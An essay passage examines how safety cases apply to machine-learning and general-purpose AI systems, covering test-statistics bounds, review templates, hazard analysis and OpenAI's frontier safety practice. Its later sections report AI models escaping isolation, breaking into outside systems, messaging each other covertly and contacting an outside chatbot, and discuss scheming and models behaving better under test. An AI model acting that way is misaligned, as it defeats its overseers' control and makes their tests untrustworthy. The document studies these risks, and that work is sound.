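Wolny and colleagues propose to avoid that obstacle with a public reference example. They want to choose an autonomous machine, write a safety case for it, and let anyone raise concerns about the argument. Participants would name common types of argument and collect the objections to each and the replies. Researchers could use the example to show where their methods strengthen the argument. The proposal also includes several versions with the same evidence and conclusion but different structures, for comparison. When the proposal appeared in 2025, they were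 still looking for a suitable machine.

Researchers could use such an example to test whether the choice of structure matters to auditors. They could give one group the AMLAS version and another the two-claim version, with the same deliberate mistakes in both, and count how many each group finds. Mistakes like those in the SMIRK results would be suitable because they are realistic and have a right answer.

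The SMIRK team used a related technique when it inspected its requirements. Reviewers first worked separately, and the team used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems remained. If one reviewer finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Two auditors of an assurance case could make the same estimate before they discuss their verdicts. A small overlap would suggest that both had missed many problems, even if both accepted the case. The estimate assumes that they search independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Auditors with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low, so one should be a safety engineer and the other a data scientist.

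## Whether the structure extends to general-purpose models

The structures above assume a model with one task and a stated scope. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Its developers do not choose all these tasks in advance. Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS, York's requirements-based method, mainly concerns models with a specific task rather than generative models.

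Whether the two Fraunhofer claims can apply to a general-purpose model depends on where it is used. Suppose that the staff of the robot's factory write notes at the end of each shift, and a language model flags any note that reports a fault in a robot's brakes. The robot then stays out of service until a mechanic has inspected it. The critical failure mode is overlooking such a note. Suppose also that a company offers the same model to the public as a chatbot.

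### What breaks without a scope

The target claim is about the probability that the next input *X* falls in *F*, the set of inputs on which the model is wrong in a way that matters. Engineers can define both for the shift notes. *X* is the next note that reports a brake fault, and *F* is the set of such notes that the model does not flag.

For the chatbot, *F* has no clear boundary. A wrong number does no harm in a pub quiz but could kill someone who asked about a medicine's dose, and the model often has no information about why a person is asking. Many requests also have no agreed right answer for a tester to check against.

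*X* is just as hard to define. The company could estimate how often the model failed last month from a random sample of that month's conversations. But people keep finding new uses for the model, and some deliberately look for failures, whereas nobody chooses the weather to make a stop-sign recogniser fail. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a wording that gets past the model's refusals. If someone publishes such a wording and 1,000 of the next ten million conversations use it, the failure probability rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times what even a perfect test would have measured before publication.

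The bound for the stop-sign recogniser does include use outside the scope, but only by assuming that the model always fails there. In the exact form, the bound is

*p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + *q*(1 − *e*),

where *q* is the out-of-scope share and *e* the part of it that the system detects. The table keeps *p* at 0.001 and *d*, the share of misses that the monitor flags, at 0.30.

| Out-of-scope share *q* | Bound with the location check (*e* = 0.495) | Bound without a check (*e* = 0) |
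|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.00095 | 0.0012 |
| 0.01 | 0.0057 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 1 |

Even if the model never failed within its scope, it would miss the target of 0.002 once *q* exceeded about 0.004 with the check, or 0.002 without it. The right-hand column is more realistic for a chatbot, which has no equivalent of a national border to check. The bound of 1 in the last row holds for any model, however often it fails. The company could instead declare every possible request within the scope, which would make *q* zero, but it would then need a test set that represents everything people will ask.

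The ALARP claim is less affected. If extra training halves the number of attacks that succeed from a fixed list of 500, it has probably helped, however often such attacks occur in use. But to decide whether a further measure is worth its cost, the developers need to know how much harm it would prevent, which again depends on how the model is used.

### Tying the claim to a system

York's researchers make the safety claim about the whole system in its setting. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument covers both general-purpose and narrow models. Its top level is an ethical argument about whether the people affected share the benefits and risks fairly. Below that, the developers use York's SACE method to argue that the system is safe in its environment. The argument about the model comes next, using AMLAS if the model has one task. If the model is general-purpose, the developers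 also have to address hazardous behaviour that arises from its wider abilities.

In the factory, how much an overlooked note matters depends on whether anyone else checks the brakes, such as a mechanic who tests them every morning. An engineer who knows the factory can find this out, but the company that trained the model can't. The company can therefore at most supply test results for the factory's assurance case, as a sensor supplier would.

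This works for hazards that arise in a particular organization's system. But if a member of the public uses the chatbot to plan an attack, there is no factory or hospital whose engineers could have written the safety case. Only the company that released the model can make the safety argument for that hazard, and it has no single setting on which to base it.

### Comparing with an existing practice

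Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer reusable templates based on a review of 112 studies. They argue that classical safety cases rely on precise specifications and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many abilities of a general-purpose model only after training it. Their templates still allow the absolute claim that a system is acceptably safe, but they add several weaker kinds:

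- Marginal: the system is at least as safe as a named alternative, such as its previous version.
- Constrained: the system is safe within stated limits, for instance with text from internal sources and authorised users.
- Capability-limited: the system cannot cause a certain harm, because it has no access to the necessary tools or because the model itself is unable or unwilling to do it.

An author can support a marginal claim by comparison, for example by showing at 95% confidence that the system's error rate is no higher than a human's. This resembles a positive risk balance, and it suits tasks without a known right answer. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to one such task, a government system's evaluation of tenders.

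Comparing two low error rates takes a lot of data. Suppose that supervisors overlook 100 of 10,000 notes about brake faults, and the model overlooks 80 of another 10,000. The model's observed miss rate is lower, but at the 95% upper bound on the difference, the model is 0.02 percentage points worse. An author who permits a margin of 0.1 points could still accept it. But if every new version only has to match the previous one within that margin, ten updates could each pass and together raise the miss rate from 1% to 2%. Comparing every version with the supervisors' original record would prevent this.

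The alternative is to compare the system's risk with a threshold. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a system counts as acceptable because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the organisation's limit is 0.25. This has the form of the Fraunhofer target claim. But a score is not a failure probability, and the example gives neither a confidence bound nor a reason for choosing 0.25, so an auditor could not tell whether 0.18 is safe.

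Lee and colleagues found similar gaps in the studies they reviewed. Authors often compare a system with a baseline without stating how well assured the baseline is or how many failures they would accept. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring in operation. The templates therefore require the author to name the comparator or threshold, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the changes that require a new check. This is an improvement, but the author still has to find a defensible number. There may also be no baseline for a harm that no earlier system could cause.

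### Returning to hazard analysis

Proposals for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, borrow the idea of a safety case from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues for using safety cases in both self-regulation and regulation. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists sixteen arguments that such a case could contain. It rates each argument by how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems, and none receives the top rating on all three.

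Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this work adopts the name but too little of the method. It concentrates on the decision to deploy, so the argument becomes that testers found nothing unacceptable in a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They also criticise a published template that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template should have explained how some test results justify a claim of "no risk", because that step is far from obvious.

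They want developers to start by identifying hazardous events, then eliminate or reduce the risk from each one and document what remains. Their example argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, has this form:

- Top goal: the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
  - Hazardous event: the model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
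    - Controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, each with evidence.
  - Hazardous event: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.
    - Controls during the same three periods, each with evidence.

The weapons branch shows how a developer would deal with residual risk. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all relevant knowledge from it, so the developer trains the model on human feedback. Because this is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or funds more measures. The owner also has to accept side effects, such as human feedback making the model flatter its users more.

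For deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. These figures can support an ALARP claim because they show what one measure achieved, but they do not support a target claim because the researchers chose the test situations to provoke scheming. Deceptive alignment also makes testing less reliable. If a model can distinguish a test from real use and behaves better in the test, even a perfectly representative set of inputs underestimates its failure rate.

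Feakins and colleagues apply ALARP to residual risk. They observe that an existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of one would dominate the assessment, and they suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. The gross disproportion test does not ease it, because if a measure has infinite benefit, the ratio of cost to benefit is zero for any finite cost. The developer could then never leave out a measure, including not releasing the model. The risk owner has to put a finite value on the harm or set an upper limit on its probability, which brings back the need for a target.

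The example argument contains no such target. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels in the capability levels that developers use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. These levels identify abilities that require safeguards, but they don't set how often a safeguard may fail, as an integrity level does for a safety function. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks standards from which developers could derive safety requirements.

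### What developers do now

Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI moved further in this direction after a July 2026 incident, described in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged messages through an internal service for software packages. A capability-limited claim that these models could not reach the internet would have been false.

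In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI then argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

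OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, then relies more on the model's alignment and on classifiers that block dangerous requests. If the evidence does not meet its standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

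OpenAI's approach contains elements of both Fraunhofer claims, but neither in full. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires that the risks of a highly capable model are "sufficiently minimized" before deployment. "Minimized" resembles ALARP without a test of cost, and the framework sets no target failure probability to define "sufficiently". The November statement also leaves the decision to a review.

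OpenAI publishes some figures that could serve as safety performance indicators. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects internet access, and that its central control system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a future breach ran for an hour, an auditor would know that the claim about stopping had failed.

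The company also relies on four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring. If each layer let through one dangerous action in ten and the layers failed independently, all four together would let through one in 10,000. Their independence is doubtful, because a model skilled enough to escape its isolation may also be better at avoiding detection.

One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to providing the evidence a target claim needs. Before staff use a model outside isolation, OpenAI replays records of work in Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how the model tends to behave. These records come from real use, so they represent it better than a list of attacks does, but they cover only one role.

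### One model in one role

Giving the model a single role makes both claims possible again. The factory's engineers can define the scope as notes that staff write on the standard form, and restrict the model's output to "brake fault", "no brake fault" or "unsure". The model's other abilities, such as writing poetry, then don't affect the target claim.

Suppose mechanics test the brakes every week anyway, so the model can be allowed to overlook one fault report in 100. To show with 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit, the engineers must test it on 917 randomly chosen reports without a miss. If the factory produces 300 a year, a little over three years of archived reports is enough. The model is also less likely to have seen these private reports in training than to have seen public test questions.

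Language models often generate text partly at random, so the model might flag a note on one run and overlook it on the next. Let φ(*x*) be the probability that the model overlooks note *x*. The failure probability is then the average of φ(*X*) over the notes that arise in operation, and one run on each of the 917 notes is still a valid test.

The sample must include the awkward notes that people actually write, such as "Ignore this morning's brake warning, it was the other robot". This note is about a fault, but a language model could treat it as an instruction. The engineers must also keep the model at the same version. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider may update a model without the user's control, and after an update the 917 results are for a model that is no longer running.

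For the ALARP claim, the engineers can log how many misses they prevented by rewording the instructions, adding a search for the word "brake" or switching to another provider's model. They can show that they chose sensibly among the available models, but not that the provider trained the model as well as was practicable. Adler and Klaes's requirement to avoid learned models where practicable applies first, and a tick box for brake faults on the form might make the language model unnecessary.

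The model's role can also grow after the test. If the factory later lets it order spare parts and decide which robots go back into service, the old results don't cover those actions, so the engineers need to identify critical failure modes for them, set new targets and run new tests.

The company that runs the public chatbot cannot restrict its use in this way. It can still argue that it has adopted every reasonable safeguard against each hazard, and support this with a record of what each safeguard achieved. It can also publish failure rates for past conversations. But it has no population from which to draw test cases for a target claim about everything the public will do with the model next year.
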